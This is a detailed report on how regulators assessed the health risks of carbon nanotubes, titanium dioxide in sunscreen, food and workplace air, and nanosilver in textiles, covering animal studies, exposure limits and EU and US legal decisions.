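The increases in lung cancer were statistically significant in males at the two higher concentrations and in females at the highest. This was strong evidence that inhaled nanotubes of this type can cause cancer in rats without exposure to another chemical. But no rat developed mesothelioma of the chest lining, the disease that the injection studies had led people to fear.

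The most likely reason is that too few fibres reached the lining early enough in the rats' lives. In 2019, Numano and colleagues put 1.5 milligrams of MWCNT-7 into rats' windpipes over 12 weeks, and 18 of 19 rats later developed mesothelioma. In *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction* (2026), Maeno, Hojo and colleagues used a similar method and found both lung tumours and mesothelioma. When they compared rats by the amount of material in the lungs, the lung tumour results resembled those of Kasai's team.

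The tubes also stay in the lung for a very long time. Kasai and Fukushima fitted a curve to the rate at which rats cleared them. If the curve holds beyond the data, clearing half the tubes would take more than 200 years. This can't be checked within a rat's lifetime, but it suggests that the tubes meet the durability condition of the fibre hypothesis.

As of August 2026, according to Maeno and colleagues, Kasai's experiment was still the only published two-year inhalation study of any carbon nanotube.

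### A limit for workplace air

People who handle the dry powder are likely to inhale the most. In *Current Intelligence Bulletin 65*, published in April 2013, the American occupational health institute, NIOSH, recommended a limit of 1 microgram of nanotubes or carbon nanofibres per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour day. It based the limit on inflammation and scarring rather than cancer, since the two-year rat study did not yet exist. The animal results mattered because workers in other dusty jobs had suffered similar lung damage, according to a press notice from NIOSH's parent agency, the CDC (*To protect worker health NIOSH recommends new exposure levels for nanomaterials*, 2013).

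NIOSH started with studies in which rats breathed nanotubes for up to 13 weeks. It estimated the lung dose at which an extra 10% of the animals would show early damage, and scaled that dose up to the larger surface area of human lungs. It then calculated the concentration in air that would give a worker the scaled dose over 45 years. The estimates ranged from roughly 0.2 to 2 micrograms per cubic metre, depending on the study and the assumptions.

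NIOSH chose 1 microgram because its standard method could not reliably measure less, and it warned that some risk might remain at that level. Its 2010 draft had proposed 7 micrograms, and *NIOSH CIB on Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers Includes Lower REL* (Bergeson, 2013) highlighted the reduction.

Jürgen Pauluhn, a toxicologist at the German company Bayer, used the same kind of data to derive a very different limit. He ran one of the 13-week studies and arrived at 50 micrograms per cubic metre for Bayer's own tangled nanotubes. He attributed the damage to overload, which can happen with many insoluble dusts when so much builds up that the lungs can no longer clear it. If he is right, workers are safe as long as they breathe too little to overload their lungs. Ahmed and colleagues doubt that overload explains all the damage, because clearance did not slow in Kasai's rats at concentrations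 that caused cancer, although those rats breathed a different type of tube.

A limit expressed as mass is also awkward for a hazard that depends on fibres. In the experiment by Rittinghausen and colleagues, a billion nanotubes longer than 5 micrometres weighed between 0.48 and 1.51 milligrams, depending on the type. At those weights, 1 microgram per cubic metre is equivalent to between 0.7 and 2 fibres per cubic centimetre:

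10⁹ fibres ÷ 480 micrograms ≈ 2.1 million fibres per microgram, or 2.1 per cubic centimetre of air

The American legal limit for asbestos is 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre. The comparison with nanotubes is rough, because inspectors usually count asbestos under a light microscope, which misses fibres as thin as most nanotubes, and because much nanotube dust is clumps. Still, a mass limit that sounds very strict may be fairly loose for straight tubes. The Netherlands adopted a non-binding reference value of 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre for stiff nanofibres that might act like asbestos.

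NIOSH's limit is only a recommendation, and OSHA, which enforces American workplace safety law, has set no limit specifically for nanotubes. The EPA imposes binding conditions on individual nanotubes that it reviews as new chemicals. The EPA's late 2024 rules on two multi-walled tubes require companies to limit exposure through measures such as enclosed equipment and ventilation, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association. Where workers need respirators, the rules sometimes require a model that cuts the amount they inhale at least a thousandfold. Tubes that a manufacturer has fixed in a polymer or built into a finished article are generally exempt, so the rules apply mainly when people might breathe loose powder.

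Measurements from American workplaces are moderately reassuring. NIOSH researchers led by Matthew Dahm visited 14 sites that made or used nanotubes or nanofibres, and in 2015 they reported that 96% of their samples of dust fine enough to reach the deep lung were below 1 microgram per cubic metre. When they included coarser dust, which can lodge higher in the airways, 30% of the samples from workers' breathing zones exceeded that level. The companies had agreed to the visits, so these sites may have been cleaner than average. No study has followed nanotube workers long enough to detect an increase in cancer, which typically takes decades to appear after asbestos exposure. Kuempel (2024) wrote in *NIOSH Risk Assessment of Engineered Nanomaterials* that relevant and reliable data, especially on long-term exposure, remained hard to find.

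### One nanotube or all of them

In October 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assessed nanotubes for the first time. Its experts placed MWCNT-7 in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", and every other nanotube in Group 3, which means the evidence did not allow a classification. The agency published the full assessment as *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017).

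Group 3 means that the evidence was too weak to classify a nanotube, not that the nanotube is safe. The experts had limited evidence on two other tubes with dimensions similar to MWCNT-7, and inadequate evidence on the rest. Judging each type on its own data kept them from labeling tubes that might be harmless as possible carcinogens, but it also meant that the most-studied product got the worst rating. A manufacturer could say that its nanotube was not listed as a possible carcinogen, even if the only reason was that nobody had tested it properly.

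ChemSec, a Swedish environmental group, took the opposite approach in November 2019, when it added carbon nanotubes as a group to its SIN ("Substitute It Now") List. They were the first nanomaterial on the list, which contains chemicals that ChemSec believes meet the EU's legal criteria for "substances of very high concern", a category that can lead to heavy restrictions. Steffen Foss Hansen, who had led the critical review of the OECD's dossiers, defended the decision in *Nature Nanotechnology* with ChemSec's toxicologist Anna Lennquist.

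Bengt Fadeel and the nanomedicine researcher Kostas Kostarelos replied that putting all nanotubes in one category was scientifically unjustified, since they differ greatly in length, stiffness and surface chemistry. A larger group of scientists, many of whom worked on uses for nanotubes, argued that a ban would also damage innovation. Hansen and Lennquist answered that the critics had misunderstood the list, which has no legal force and does not ban anything.

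On the evidence available in 2019, Fadeel and Kostarelos had the better scientific argument. The injection studies had found a sharp difference between straight and tangled tubes, which a single category did not reflect. But ChemSec's approach assigned the burden of proof more sensibly. Buyers often did not know which kind of tube a product contained, and most kinds had never been tested long term. A group listing gives manufacturers a reason to show that their tube is different, whereas under IARC's approach they gain nothing from testing it.

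### The European classification

The EU chose a definition based on shape. Germany's occupational safety institute proposed classifying a range of multi-walled tubes together, and the National Law Review reported that the institute had extended the range well beyond the nanoscale, to tubes up to 3 micrometres thick. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee adopted its opinion in March 2022. The Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2564* (2024) in June 2024, and it has applied since 1 May 2026.

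The regulation covers multi-walled carbon tubes at least 30 nanometres but less than 3 micrometres in diameter, at least 5 micrometres long, and more than three times as long as they are wide. It classifies them as category 1B carcinogens by inhalation, meaning that the EU presumes, largely from animal evidence, that they can cause cancer in humans. It also classifies them as damaging the lungs through prolonged or repeated inhalation. European employers must replace a category 1B carcinogen where technically possible, and otherwise use closed systems or keep exposure as low as they can.

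Industry groups had objected. JBCE, which represents Japanese companies in Europe, argued that thick tubes, coiled tubes and many other forms do not act like asbestos. It proposed narrowing the range to tubes with an average diameter below 150 nanometres and using the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. In its comments on the proposal (2022), the Japanese industry group NBCI wrote that the definition did not make clear which products it covered, and suggested applying it only if at least 80% of the fibres fell within the stated dimensions. The Commission found that the objectors' information did not cast enough doubt on the committee's analysis.

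NBCI had a practical point, since nanotubes in a single batch vary in length and diameter. JBCE's point about thickness also has some support. Maeno and colleagues cite two-year studies in which much thicker straight tubes, delivered into rats' windpipes, caused no significant increase in tumours. They think a rule based on length relative to width "may not be adequate", but they are mainly concerned about the tubes it leaves out.

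### Tangled tubes and electric cars

Since 2020 several experiments have suggested that thin, tangled nanotubes can cause lung cancer too. Saleh and colleagues put either straight or tangled tubes into rats' windpipes and waited two years. At the higher dose of 1 milligram, seven rats given tangled tubes about 7 nanometres thick developed lung tumours, compared with four given straight tubes, three given blue asbestos and one in the control group. In 2022 the same team tested double-walled tubes and found lung tumours in 7 of 24 rats at the highest dose, compared with 1 of 25 controls. The researchers did not find in either study that the tangled tubes had caused mesothelioma of the kind linked to asbestos.

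These results are less certain than those for MWCNT-7. Much of the work comes from one group of Japanese researchers, including several who wrote the 2025 review, and putting material into the windpipe delivers it far faster than breathing does. Nobody has published a two-year inhalation study of tangled tubes. But shorter inhalation studies by other teams, including Pauluhn's, found that such tubes inflame the lungs, and at higher concentrations the inflammation persisted after exposure ended. Chronic inflammation could plausibly cause cancer even without long, stiff fibres.

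Carbon nanotubes are now used in electric car batteries. The powder that stores lithium in a battery's positive electrode conducts electricity poorly, so manufacturers mix in some form of carbon. Nanotubes can link the powder's grains with less material than carbon black needs, which leaves more room for the powder itself. Demand from electric car makers has helped turn nanotubes into a bulk product, and Ahmed and colleagues put world production at more than 14,400 tons in 2022. Many of the multi-walled tubes sold for batteries are only about 10 nanometres thick, so the EU's new cancer classification, which has a 30-nanometre threshold, does not apply to them.

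A driver is very unlikely to inhale nanotubes from a sealed battery. The risk is to people who make the powder, mix it into electrode paste, or shred old batteries for recycling. Rasmussen and colleagues note that inhalation is the main route of exposure for dry powder, while skin contact matters more once the particles are in a liquid. A battery factory can therefore avoid most of the dust by buying nanotubes already mixed into liquid, but the supplier's workers still handle the powder.

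Monitoring these workplaces is difficult. NIOSH's standard method measures elemental carbon, so it cannot easily distinguish nanotubes from the carbon black and graphite that battery factories also use. Optical particle counters do not detect particles below 300 nanometres. NIOSH has investigated Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials by how they scatter light, as a more sensitive way to detect nanotubes in air.

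Toxicologists could test the hazard of nanotubes without knowing that they would end up in car batteries. They correctly predicted from shape and durability alone that straight tubes could cause mesothelioma in animals, and they had confirmed it by 2008, well before the battery market grew rapidly. That was early enough for careful companies to enclose their equipment or choose a different tube. The prediction was much less useful for estimating risk, which depends on how much dust each job produces. It also covered only one way a particle can cause cancer, so a company that relied on shape alone could have chosen thin, tangled tubes for its batteries and wrongly assumed they needed no long-term test.

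## Titanium dioxide in sunscreen, food and workplace air

Titanium dioxide is a white powder that does not dissolve in water. Manufacturers use it in paint, plastics, paper, cosmetics, pills and food, and American factories made about 1.45 million tonnes of it in 2007. Carbon nanotubes mainly concern the people who handle them at work, but almost everyone comes into contact with titanium dioxide, on the skin, in the gut or in the lungs. A different regulator is responsible for each of these routes of exposure, and the regulators have reached different conclusions about the same substance.

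### Why the route into the body matters

Most of an adult's skin has an outer layer of dead cells about 10 micrometres thick, 500 times the width of a 20-nanometre particle. The gut lining evolved to absorb substances, but it lets through very little titanium dioxide. The deep lung has no layer of dead cells, and an insoluble particle that lands there stays until a macrophage carries it away. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) considers inhalation the route with the highest potential risk and sees no health risk from contact with intact skin (*ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification as "probably carcinogenic when inhaled"*).

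Sunscreen can also expose a person to far more titanium dioxide by weight than factory air does, but the amount matters only if the particles get through the skin. Laboratories test sunscreens at 2 milligrams per square centimetre. At that rate an adult needs about 35 grams to cover the whole body. If the sunscreen is 25% titanium dioxide, the highest concentration the EU allows, those 35 grams contain nearly 9 grams of it. A worker in a dusty factory might inhale a few milligrams in a shift.

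The powder also varies by use. Sunscreen makers use nanoscale particles to avoid leaving a white film, which *Optimizing Sunscreen Safety* notes is most noticeable on darker skin. Food companies want whiteness, so they buy a coarser pigment that contains some nanoparticles by accident.

### Sunscreen on the skin

Researchers often measure skin penetration by tape stripping. They apply sunscreen to a patch of skin, wait, then repeatedly stick on and peel off adhesive tape, removing a thin layer of dead cells each time. If titanium appears only in the first few strips, it has stayed near the surface. In an experiment described in *Identification of the mechanisms that drive the toxicity of TiO2 particulates*, Mavon and colleagues applied 20-nanometre particles to human skin and waited five hours. They recovered almost all of the sunscreen with 15 strips and found no titanium dioxide in the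 deeper skin.

Lademann and colleagues repeatedly applied sunscreen to volunteers and took biopsies. According to *Toxicology and clinical potential of nanoparticles*, they found particles in the open part of some hair follicles but none in the living layers of the skin. No follicle held as much as 1% of the applied titanium.

These tests were short compared with a summer of sunscreen use. *Titanium dioxide in our everyday life; is it safe?* notes that most studies lasted 48 hours or less, but it also describes longer experiments by Wu and colleagues. They treated pigs' ears for 30 days with particles of 4 to 90 nanometres, which got no further than the deep epidermis, the lower part of the skin's outer layer. When they treated hairless mice for 60 days, particles passed through the skin and the mice developed lesions in several organs. But hairless mice have abnormal hair follicles and more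 fat in their outer skin than people do, so the result may not apply to humans.

Pig skin is a better model of human skin. Sadrieh and colleagues, who included FDA scientists, put sunscreens containing 5% titanium dioxide on minipigs for four weeks, comparing coated nanoparticles, uncoated nanoparticles and larger particles. They found a few isolated particles in the deeper skin and concluded that no significant amount had passed through the epidermis.

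People often put sunscreen on skin that is burnt, dry or freshly shaved. *Titanium Dioxide Nanoparticles in Food and Personal Care Products* reports that slight damage did not increase penetration in most comparative studies, although nobody should put sunscreen on an open wound. There is good evidence that the particles do not get through healthy skin. There is less evidence for daily use over many years, but nobody has convincingly explained how particles that stay out for a month could start getting in later.

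Titanium dioxide can also damage the surface it is on, because some forms produce reactive molecules when they absorb ultraviolet light. In 2008 Australian researchers traced patches of badly weathered paint on new steel roofs to the sunscreen on builders' hands. The crystal form anatase is much more reactive than another form, rutile, and manufacturers reduce the effect by coating the particles with materials such as silica or alumina.

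### Rules for cosmetics in Europe and the United States

The EU's 2009 cosmetics regulation was one of the first laws with provisions specifically for nanomaterials. Five years earlier, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had asked for an independent scientific committee and a label, and the regulation came close to meeting that request.

A company that wants to sell a cosmetic containing a nanomaterial must normally notify the European Commission six months beforehand. It has to identify the material and supply particle sizes, the quantity it expects to sell, safety data and the likely exposure. If the Commission has doubts, it asks the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety, a panel of outside experts, for an opinion. The rule is stricter for ultraviolet filters, colours and preservatives, which companies may use only if they are on an approved list. Since July 2013, labels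 have also had to show "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanoscale ingredient.

The committee judged that nanoscale titanium dioxide was safe on the skin at up to 25% of a sunscreen, and in 2016 the EU gave it a separate entry on the approved list. The entry sets conditions on particle size, crystal form, coating and reactivity to light. An approval for "titanium dioxide" would have covered the forms that damage roof paint as well as those the committee had assessed. So the committee had to specify the material closely even though it was reviewing only one application.

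In the United States sunscreens are non-prescription drugs, and the FDA decides which active ingredients they may contain. In 2019 it reviewed the 16 on its list and proposed to treat only titanium dioxide and zinc oxide as generally recognised as safe and effective. It wanted more data on 12 of the others, largely because studies had shown that some of them pass through the skin into the blood. The American and European systems reached nearly the same conclusion about lotions, but European rules require a label showing that the product contains nanoparticles. American rules require neither that label nor a separate assessment of the nanoscale form.

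Sprays raised a different concern, since users may inhale some of the mist. EU law bans nanoscale titanium dioxide in sprays that could carry it into the user's lungs. BfR points out that some pump sprays remain legal because their droplets are too large to reach the lungs. The FDA's 2019 proposal would have required manufacturers of spray sunscreens to test the size of what comes out of the can. Application-level testing is most useful in cases like this, where the same ingredient at the same concentration is acceptable in a tube but not in some aerosols.

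### Publicity about nanoparticles in Australia

Australia has one of the world's highest rates of skin cancer, and its government has spent decades persuading people to use sunscreen. In the late 2000s the Australian branch of Friends of the Earth campaigned against nanoparticles in sunscreens and published guides to products without them. Australia's medicines regulator reviewed the evidence several times and concluded that the particles stayed on the surface of the skin or in its dead outer layer.

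In February 2012 a government department announced the results of an online poll of 1,000 people. One in three had heard or read about risks from nanoparticles in sunscreen. Of those, 13% said they would be less likely to use any sunscreen, with or without nanoparticles. Officials presented this as evidence that the publicity was putting people at risk of skin cancer.

Thirteen per cent of a third is only about 4% of everyone polled, or some 40 people. They were saying what they might do, and the poll did not measure how much sunscreen anyone used. It also found that about one in five would go out of their way to avoid nanoparticles. They could have done so safely by choosing another product if those containing nanoparticles had been labelled, but Australia did not require this. The officials still had a valid concern, because a warning about a hazard in one product can cause harm if people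 respond by giving up something that protects them. The evidence of harm from sunlight is far stronger than any evidence of harm from titanium dioxide on the skin.

### The food additive E171

Food companies used titanium dioxide, under the code E171, to whiten or brighten sweets, chewing gum, icing and sauces. It adds no nutrition and does not preserve food. In 2016, decades after the EU had approved it, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reassessed it as part of a programme covering all older additives.

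EFSA's experts thought E171 consisted mainly of larger particles, with nanoparticles making up less than 3.2% of its mass. They had no concerns about DNA damage, and a long-term feeding study had found no harm in rats given 2,250 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, far more than anyone eats. But they had too little data on effects on reproduction and asked for a new study.

Soon afterwards, Bettini and colleagues reported that E171 had caused rats to develop aberrant crypt foci, small clusters of abnormal glands in the colon that can precede cancer. EFSA looked at that study and three others in 2018 and saw no reason to reopen its opinion. It reached the same view in 2019 after a French review, but France suspended the additive from January 2020.

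EFSA changed its mind in May 2021, in an opinion by Younes, Aquilina and colleagues (2021), *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive*, partly because it now had to consider a wider range of evidence. Particle counts from the manufacturers showed that up to half of the particles in E171 could be smaller than 100 nanometres. As with the powder in the earlier example of the 50% rule, a small share of the mass can be a large share of the number. E171 fell just short of the 50% threshold, so it was not legally a nanomaterial. But EFSA had widened its own guidance in 2018 to cover materials with a smaller nanoscale fraction, so it had to consider experiments on titanium dioxide nanoparticles as well as on the additive itself.

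Those experiments raised the doubt about DNA. Younes and colleagues concluded that titanium dioxide particles can break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, but do not cause mutations in individual genes. They found no clear link between the damage and the particles' size, shape or crystal form, so they could not name a size above which the pigment would be safe. They also could not tell whether there is a dose below which no damage occurs.

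Experts set an acceptable daily intake by finding a dose with no effect and dividing it by a safety factor. This calculation requires a threshold below which the particles do no harm. It works if particles harm DNA only indirectly, for instance by causing inflammation that the body can cope with at low doses. If particles damage DNA directly, even a small dose may carry some risk, and the calculation is not valid. EFSA did not know which was true, so it could not set a safe intake and concluded that E171 "can no longer be considered as safe".

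Most of the other results in the same opinion were reassuring. The new industry-funded reproduction study found no effect on fertility or development at up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day. The rats also did not develop aberrant crypt foci, even at a hundred times the 10 milligrams that had produced them in Bettini's study. The results probably differed because the samples were prepared differently. Bettini's team dispersed the particles in liquid and kept them from clumping before giving them to the rats, whereas EFSA was unsure how many free nanoparticles the animals in the later study were exposed to. Neither experiment shows what happens when a person eats a white sweet, since food and digestion also affect how the particles clump.

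The EU withdrew its approval of E171 in January 2022. A six-month transition followed, and from 8 August companies could no longer put food containing the additive on the market. EU law requires an additive to be shown to be safe to stay on the approved list, so a doubt about safety nobody could resolve was enough to remove E171.

### Why other countries kept it

The FDA and regulators in Britain, Canada, and Australia and New Zealand disagreed with EFSA's opinion. British advisers thought the weight of evidence did not support it. In 2023, the joint FAO/WHO expert committee on food additives also disagreed and reaffirmed that the pigment was safe at the levels people eat.

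Much of the disagreement is over which particles are relevant. In *Titanium Dioxide as a Color Additive in Foods*, the FDA objects that some of the DNA tests used materials unlike the food pigment, and that some dosed animals by routes unrelated to eating. Health Canada left out studies on nanoparticles alone, according to *Watchdog group to consumers*, an article by CSPI, an American consumer group that wants the pigment out of food. Assessors who accept only tests on the additive as sold have fewer worrying results to explain.

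The FDA also relies on American government feeding studies that did not link titanium dioxide to cancer. In one of them, published in 1979, researchers gave groups of 50 rats and 50 mice of each sex food containing 2.5% or 5% titanium dioxide for 103 weeks. The only suspicious result was thyroid tumours in 6 of 44 female rats at the higher dose, compared with 1 of 48 untreated females, but other studies had found similar rates in untreated rats of that strain. The researchers concluded that eating the pigment did not cause cancer in those animals. EFSA in effect replies that nobody has done an appropriately designed cancer study on the nanoparticles.

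The FDA's objection that the samples were unrepresentative is reasonable, but weaker than it first appears. EFSA had already given little weight to experiments on particles below 30 nanometres, because these made up no more than about 1% of the particles in E171. The DNA damage also did not clearly depend on particle size, so there is no obvious reason to dismiss every nanoparticle study. However, EFSA concluded only that the pigment might damage DNA, and feeding animals very high doses for two years had not caused tumours. On this evidence, the risk to someone who eats an occasional white sweet is probably small. Removing the pigment from food would also do little harm, because it only changes how food looks. A regulator could therefore reasonably ban it in food on evidence too weak to justify banning a sunscreen.

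US rules still allow titanium dioxide at up to 1% of a food's weight, and labels can list it simply as "artificial color". In 2023 several health and environmental groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund, petitioned the FDA to withdraw its approval. The agency accepted the petition for filing on 14 April. It had 90 days to respond and could extend that to 180, according to *FDA invites comment on petition seeking to repeal color additive listing*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In CSPI's *Public health groups urge FDA to cancel approval of titanium dioxide*, Tom Neltner of the Environmental Defense Fund said he hoped the agency would meet the 180-day deadline.

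The FDA missed the deadline by years. In August 2025 it said it was taking steps to speed up the review. Its table of chemicals under review, dated 12 May 2026, still listed titanium dioxide under "scientific assessment", with a review of possible action yet to come. National Law Review's *FDA Revokes Authorizations of Substances for Use in Color Additive Production* (2026) reported that the agency decided other petitions about substances used in colour additives on 9 November 2026. The titanium dioxide petition was not among them.

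### Dust in the lungs of rats

The evidence that titanium dioxide can cause cancer comes mainly from rats that breathed it. NIOSH's *Occupational Exposure to Titanium Dioxide* (2011) reviews three long-term experiments. In two of them, researchers were testing printer toner or diesel exhaust and included titanium dioxide for comparison, as a dust presumed to be harmless.

| Experiment | Particles | Concentration (milligrams per cubic metre) | Lung tumours |
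|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 1985 | Fine | 10 and 50 | No increase |
| Lee and colleagues, 1985 | Fine | 250 | Benign tumours in 25 of 151 rats |
| Muhle and colleagues, 1991 | Fine | 5 | 2 of 100 rats, against 3 of 100 untreated |
| Heinrich and colleagues, 1995 | Nanoscale | About 10 | 13 adenocarcinomas in 100 rats, against 1 in 217 untreated |

Heinrich's rats breathed the dust for 18 hours a day, five days a week, and Lee's for 6. Multiplying concentration by hours gives a rough comparison of the exposures:

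Lee: 250 × 30 hours = 7,500 a week

Heinrich: 10 × 90 hours = 900 a week

The nanoscale powder therefore produced tumours at about an eighth of the exposure by mass. The comparison is crude, because the two teams used different strains of rat and Heinrich's team watched the animals for an extra six months. But NIOSH also found that nanoscale titanium dioxide was much more potent by mass when it used the amount of dust left in the lungs as the dose. When NIOSH used the dust's surface area instead, the results for both powders fell on one curve. This is strong evidence for surface area as the dose metric for this dust in rats' lungs.

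NIOSH concluded that titanium dioxide can lead to lung cancer through lasting inflammation rather than by attacking DNA directly. Too many particles in the lung cause the inflammation, which damages tissue and makes cells divide. Several other dusts that dissolve poorly and have little toxicity of their own have the same effect. If NIOSH is right, keeping exposure below the level that causes inflammation should also prevent the tumours, though the agency could not rule out a direct effect from individual nanoparticles.

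The rat may exaggerate the danger to people. Heinrich also exposed mice and found no increase in tumours, although 30% of the untreated mice had lung tumours, which would have hidden a modest effect. In *No evidence for carcinogenicity of titanium dioxide nanoparticles in 26-week inhalation study*, Yamano, Takeda and colleagues (2022) used mice bred to develop cancer quickly and saw no increase after 26 weeks of exposure to as much as 32 milligrams per cubic metre. Hamsters, which clear the particles from their lungs quickly, hardly reacted to them. One large European study of workers found 23% more deaths from lung cancer than in the general population, but the death rate was no higher among the most heavily exposed workers than among the rest, which suggests that smoking or something else may have been responsible. Other worker studies found no link, and NIOSH thought they were too small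 to confirm or refute the rat results.

In 2011 NIOSH recommended limits of 2.4 milligrams per cubic metre for fine titanium dioxide and 0.3 for nanoscale, to keep the added risk of lung cancer over a working life below 1 in 1,000. NIOSH (2011) said it had never before issued separate guidelines for the same chemical based on size. It classed only the nanoscale form as a potential occupational carcinogen, because it doubted that the tumours seen in tests of the fine form at 250 milligrams per cubic metre had much relevance to workplaces. Most toxicologists no longer consider that concentration acceptable in a test. The binding American limit was 15 milligrams per cubic metre of total dust, whatever the particle size.

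### The European classification and the courts

Europe tried to address the same evidence through its law on classifying and labelling chemicals. In 2016 the French agency ANSES proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen, which the Commission adopted in 2019. (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide*, 2025)

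The classification applied to powders in which at least 1% of the particles were 10 micrometres across or less, small enough to breathe in. Ten micrometres is a hundred times the usual upper limit for a nanomaterial, so the rule covered ordinary pigment as well. It also required warnings on other products, such as a label telling people not to breathe the mist from certain paints.

Manufacturers and users of titanium dioxide sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. The case turned on Heinrich's experiment and on whether the rats' lungs had been so overloaded that the tumours meant little. One way to judge overload is by how much space the particles take up inside the macrophages. The volume of a solid is its mass divided by its density, and the risk committee had used the density of solid titanium dioxide. But the particles clump, and a clump contains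 gaps. If half of each clump is empty space, the same mass takes up twice the volume:

volume of clumps = mass / (density × solid fraction)

The committee might therefore have underestimated the overload. The General Court held that this was a manifest error and that the experiment was not reliable enough to support the classification.

France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the General Court had overstepped by deciding for itself which density was correct, but it upheld the annulment because the committee had failed to consider how clumping might affect its calculation. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirmed in December that the classification no longer applied.

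The ruling was about how the committee had reasoned, and neither court found that the dust was safe. A new proposal that dealt with clumping could in principle restart the process. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has separately classified titanium dioxide as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" since 2006.

The General Court had given a second reason, which matters more for other nanomaterials. The law covers substances with an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, and the court thought titanium dioxide did not have one, because the harm came from too many particles piling up in the lung. The Court of Justice declined to rule on this, as the first reason was enough. Its Advocate General, Tamara Ćapeta, had argued that a hazard could be intrinsic even if it depended on a substance's physical form. Her reading is better if the law is to deal with nanomaterials, because their hazards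 often depend on size and shape. A court that took the narrower view could make it harder to classify any dust whose chemistry is harmless.

### Total exposure and the unsettled question about DNA

Regulators judged each use separately, so they could treat a lotion, a spray and a sweet differently, and their decisions on the lotion and the spray fit the evidence well. This approach works less well for someone who uses toothpaste containing titanium dioxide, takes pills coated with it and works in a paint factory. EFSA estimated intake from food. NIOSH considered only inhalation at work and warned against applying its conclusions elsewhere. None of these assessments covered one person's combined exposure from all sources.

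For most short-lived chemicals this would matter less. But EFSA estimated that absorbed titanium dioxide has a half-life in the body of 200 to 450 days, based on animal studies. With a constant daily intake, the amount in the body levels off at

daily amount absorbed × half-life / ln 2

which here means between about 290 and 650 days' worth of absorbed particles. If the gut absorbs 0.5%, roughly the most that EFSA thought likely for E171 in mice, the body would eventually hold as much as the person swallows in about one and a half to three days. That is a modest amount. It is also a total to which food, toothpaste and medicines all contribute, and dust in the lungs adds a store of its own. Sunscreen on intact skin adds practically nothing, so a proper sum would not need to include every product.

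The uncertainty about DNA damage extended beyond food. European drug companies may still colour pills with E171, largely because replacing it in so many medicines would be slow and could cause shortages. In 2025, the consumer safety committee was still reassessing the pigment in toothpaste, which people partly swallow. According to BfR, the committee said in 2024 that the cosmetic grades differ from E171. EFSA also examined titanium dioxide in animal feed and again could not rule out DNA damage. Inhalation was another concern, as *Safety and efficacy of a feed additive consisting of titanium dioxide* describes one form so dusty that users were very likely to breathe it in. The EU refused to authorise titanium dioxide in feed in 2021.

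Some of these differences are reasonable, since a pill benefits a patient more than a white sweet benefits a child. But these regulators would all find it useful to know whether the particles themselves damage DNA directly, and at what dose. None of them was clearly responsible for finding out. The European Chemicals Agency ordered producers to describe the nanoforms they sold, a first step towards knowing which ones to test, but its Board of Appeal annulled the order in 2017. The cosmetics committee could approve sunscreen without an answer because the particles stay out of the body. Once the EU had banned E171 in food, European food companies had little reason to pay for a long-term study, and companies in countries that still allowed it did not need one to keep selling it.

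## Silver nanoparticles in textiles: a licence tested in court

Manufacturers use titanium dioxide for its colour or to block sunlight, but they add silver to clothing to kill microbes. US law therefore treats the silver as a pesticide, and generally nobody may sell a pesticide until the EPA has registered it. Only medicines law gives American officials much stronger powers than pesticide law before a product goes on sale.

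The argument over silver began with a washing machine that Samsung sold in the mid-2000s. It passed an electric current through silver plates, releasing silver ions into the wash to kill bacteria. The EPA first classed the machine as a device, like a germ-killing ultraviolet lamp, which meant it needed no registration. Wastewater utilities objected that the silver would go down the drain and might harm the bacteria they use to treat sewage. The EPA reversed its position in 2006, and in September 2007 it announced that companies had to register such machines as pesticides. It added that the decision was not about nanotechnology, because it had no evidence that the machine produced nanoparticles.

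In May 2008 the International Center for Technology Assessment and other groups, seeking a decision specifically about nanotechnology, petitioned the EPA to regulate nanosilver products as new pesticides. By then companies were selling nanosilver in odour-resistant clothes and food containers, a trend recorded in the Woodrow Wilson Center's product inventory (Kessler 2011, *Engineered Nanoparticles in Consumer Products*). In *Governance of Nanotechnology and Nanomaterials*, George Kimbrell, one of the petitioners' lawyers, called registration the EPA's strongest tool for controlling nanoscale pesticides. Pesticide law let the agency make a company test its product before selling it.

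### How silver kills microbes, and when a sock is a pesticide

Silver ions bind to proteins in a bacterium, disable enzymes it needs and damage its outer membrane. A silver particle releases these ions as its surface reacts with oxygen and moisture. Smaller particles have more surface per gram, so they can usually release ions faster.

In November 2009 the EPA asked a panel of outside scientists whether nanosilver needed separate treatment. The panel knew of no evidence that ions from nanoparticles behave differently from other silver ions. But it thought nanoparticles might release ions at a different rate and carry them directly into tissues and cells. It therefore advised the EPA to treat nanosilver differently from ordinary silver, and not to assume that one kind of nanosilver was as safe as another.

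American law defines a pesticide as a substance intended to prevent, destroy, repel or mitigate a pest, and pests include bacteria. Because the definition depends on intent, silver added to a sock to kill bacteria is a pesticide, while silver in a ring is not. The sock itself does not need to be registered if its maker uses a registered silver additive as the EPA allows and claims only to protect the sock, for example from odour-causing bacteria. A maker who claims that the sock protects the wearer from disease must register the sock as well.

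The EPA did not answer the 2008 petition until 2015. JD Supra reported that the agency kept this exemption for treated articles but agreed to use nanosilver data when assessing any silver that a product releases as nanoparticles. By then the agency had already had to decide on two nanosilver products.

### Selling a product while the studies are still missing

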